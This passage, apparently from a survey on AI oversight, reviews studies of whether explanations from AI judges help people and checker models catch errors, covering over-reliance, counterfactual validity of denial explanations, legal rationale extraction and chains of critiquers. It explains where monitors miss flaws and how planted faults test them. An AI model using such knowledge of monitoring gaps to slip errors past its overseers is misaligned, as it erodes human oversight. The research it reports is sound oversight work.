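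The researchers then showed raters different parts of the AI's output for these sentences. Raters who saw its explanation, label and confidence relied on the AI too much. Showing only search results and quoted evidence helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. With this help, overall accuracy reached 91.3%, which implies that raters got about 85% of the 280 sentences right. Some of that increase may have come from practice. As raters gained experience, evidence stopped helping them, and help that revealed the AI's opinion made them less accurate.

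Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, found a similar problem. Participants checked details that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the details were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third had a language model's explanation. People with the explanation were fast but accepted more wrong details. People with the three paragraphs were also fast, and about as accurate as those with the full article.

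This was a hard test for explanations. The prompt told the model to justify the extracted detail even when it was wrong, though the model sometimes objected instead. Participants in that group also had no article to compare the explanation with, so the study's design made the second premise false. Still, many readers of a judge's explanations are in much the same position. Mikhailov and colleagues found that judges' explanations support their wrong verdicts about as well as their right ones.

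Explanations can also help people catch a model's mistakes. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment with questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. Participants saw predictions from a model that was right on 60% of the questions. They answered 48.5% correctly with the prediction alone, 55.5% when it came with an expert's explanation, and 72.5% when it came with a language model's explanation. The difference is large, although the published statistics suggest that only 80 to 90 people took part.

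Accuracy in this experiment has two parts:

$$\text{accuracy} = p \times \text{agreement} + (1-p) \times \text{recovery}$$

Here $p$ is the model's accuracy, agreement is how often people follow it when it is right, and recovery is how often they reach the right answer when it is wrong. For people who saw only the prediction, this gives $0.6 \times 62.5\% + 0.4 \times 27.5\% = 48.5\%$. Perfect agreement would contribute only 60 percentage points, so people who scored 72.5% must have corrected some of the model's mistakes.

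Explanations probably helped here partly because an LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to check the reasoning. With the animal articles, the reader needed a document they didn't have.

The formula also shows why overall accuracy is a poor measure of oversight. Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time. Without explanations, raters accept 85% of its correct verdicts and catch 50% of its errors, so they are right 81.5% of the time. With explanations, they accept 95% of the correct verdicts but catch only 30% of the errors. Their accuracy rises to 88.5%, but they miss 7 errors in every 100 verdicts instead of 5.

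### A true reason that doesn't help

Developers can avoid the cost of human raters by having a second model check the explanation, but the result depends heavily on what they ask that model. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) tested this on explanations of denied requests. Fixed rules, not AI judges, decided the requests. The rules included American rules on food assistance, public housing and student aid, and rules that control access to software.

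In one case, a family applying for public housing has too many assets and also owns a suitable home. Either fact alone is enough for a denial. A language model explains that the family's assets exceed the limit, which is true. But if the family reduces its assets and applies again, it will still be denied because it owns a home.

An explanation passes Arunkumar V's test if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision:

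$$\text{valid}(e) = 1 \iff \exists\, y \in [x]_{F \setminus \Delta} : D(y) = \text{ALLOW}$$

Here $x$ is the request, $F$ is the set of all its facts, $D$ is the decision rule and $\Delta$ is the set of cited facts that the person could change without asking for something different. The expression $[x]_{F \setminus \Delta}$ means every version of the request that differs from $x$ only in the facts in $\Delta$. For the family, $\Delta$ contains only its assets, and no value for them leads to approval, so the explanation would have to cite home ownership as well. The same is true of a judge with two reasons for a verdict, each sufficient alone.

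Because the rules are computer programs with a limited number of possible inputs, Arunkumar V could calculate the correct result for each explanation. A language model identified which facts each explanation cited, and this was the only uncertain step. One person also labelled 200 explanations by hand, and these labels led to the same result as the model's for 95% of them.

Three models then checked 2,800 explanations of denials that had several reasons. They rated each explanation from 1 to 5 on whether its reasons were true, whether changing exactly the facts it named would get the request approved, and how good it was overall. The table reports AUROC, the probability that a checker rates a working explanation higher than a failing one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing would score 0.5.

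| Checker | Rated 4 or 5 for correct reasons | AUROC: correct reasons | AUROC: would it work? | AUROC: overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87% | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89% | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.84 |

The checkers are only partly to blame for the low figures for correct reasons. The family's explanation gives a true reason, so a perfect checker should rate it as correct even though it doesn't work. An exact test of whether explanations cited a reason that the rules had applied also separated working explanations from failing ones no better than chance. But the checkers also judged correctness poorly, as their ratings predicted the results of that exact test only slightly better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.56.

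The ratings for overall quality look good partly because the checkers had just answered the question about the outcome. When GPT-6 Luna answered one question at a time, its AUROC for quality fell from 0.94 to 0.89 on the same explanations, while its AUROC for the outcome stayed at about 0.97.

A checker of a judge's explanation could answer a similar question, such as whether Answer A would still win if Answer B had the boiling point right. This is harder than the housing case because the checker has the housing rules but not the judge's, so it has to predict another model's behaviour. A developer who can run the judge can correct the boiling point and get a new verdict, which is more reliable than a second model's prediction.

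Asking for every reason also helped, raising the share of explanations that worked from 23% to 84% for Gemma 3 12B. As with CriticGPT, longer lists had a drawback. For ten of the eleven smallest models, a larger share of the cited facts was irrelevant to the decision.

### Legal experts and model raters

In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) compared model checkers with a human expert. They trained a classifier to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation, then used two techniques to extract the text that had influenced its predictions. One legal expert picked out passages from the same ten cases. A second expert assessed whether the passages in all three sets, 30 documents in total, supported a violation and were sufficient to establish one.

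The second expert rejected the extracted text on both counts in nine of ten cases for one technique and seven of ten for the other. Much of the text was unreadable, such as "agreement . 7 . on". Yet the technique with seven rejections had done best on two common tests of faithfulness, one that keeps only the extracted text and one that removes it. An explanation can therefore contain text that influenced a model and still be useless to a person checking it.

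Three open-weight language models answered the same questions about the 30 documents. The researchers measured the models' agreement with the expert using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The best result was 0.40, for Llama 3.1 70B on sufficiency, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.71, which ranges from almost no agreement beyond chance to quite good agreement. The documents also cover only ten cases, a single expert provided the reference ratings, and the models are now old. Namazov and colleagues are right to advise against relying on the models' ratings, but their sample is too small to show how good or bad the models were.

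### Who checks the checker?

A developer who uses one model to check a judge's explanations needs a reason to trust the checker. Saunders and colleagues suggested training "critiquers of critiquers". McAleese and colleagues described critiques as the first step in a longer chain of assistants that help people evaluate other assistants, but they did not know when another step would be worth adding.

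Such a chain is useful only if each check is easier than the one before it and a person or a program can settle the last one. The 3-SAT puzzles are an example. A solver has to assign true or false to each variable so that every clause in a long formula holds. A critique names one clause that fails, and anyone can check that clause in seconds. In other cases, the checks don't get easier. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a plan to solve climate change, which raises hard economic questions that in turn depend on predictions about climate change.

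Extra checkers also can't recover flaws that the judge never mentioned. Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers contain a flaw. A judge reports 150 of these flaws and invents another 300. Each checker passes 90% of the real flaws it sees and 20% of the invented ones:

| Stage | Real flaws | Invented flaws | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's reports | 150 | 300 | 33% |
| After one checker | 135 | 60 | 69% |
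| After a second checker with independent errors | about 122 | 12 | 91% |
| After a second checker that makes the same errors | 135 | 60 | 69% |

The independent checker makes the reports much more trustworthy, but the two checkers together also discard 28 real flaws. The 50 flaws that the judge missed don't appear at any stage. A checker would have to assess the answers from scratch to find them, which is the judge's original task.

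An explanation is easiest to check when it makes a claim that someone can settle without trusting another model's opinion, for example by running a program, counting characters or finding a quotation in a document. When the checker has to be another model, people can grade a random sample of its decisions. The sample has to be large enough to estimate precisely how often the checker agrees with people. The margin of error is about 3 percentage points if they agree on 95% of 200 explanations, but about 14 points if they agree on 80% of 30.

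People may not be able to grade even a sample of the most difficult answers. In that case, a developer can plant a known fault, as the contractors did for CriticGPT, and see whether the judge reports it and the checker passes the report. However, McAleese and colleagues warn that the bugs people insert are quite different from the mistakes models make, so a checker that does well on planted faults may do worse on real ones.
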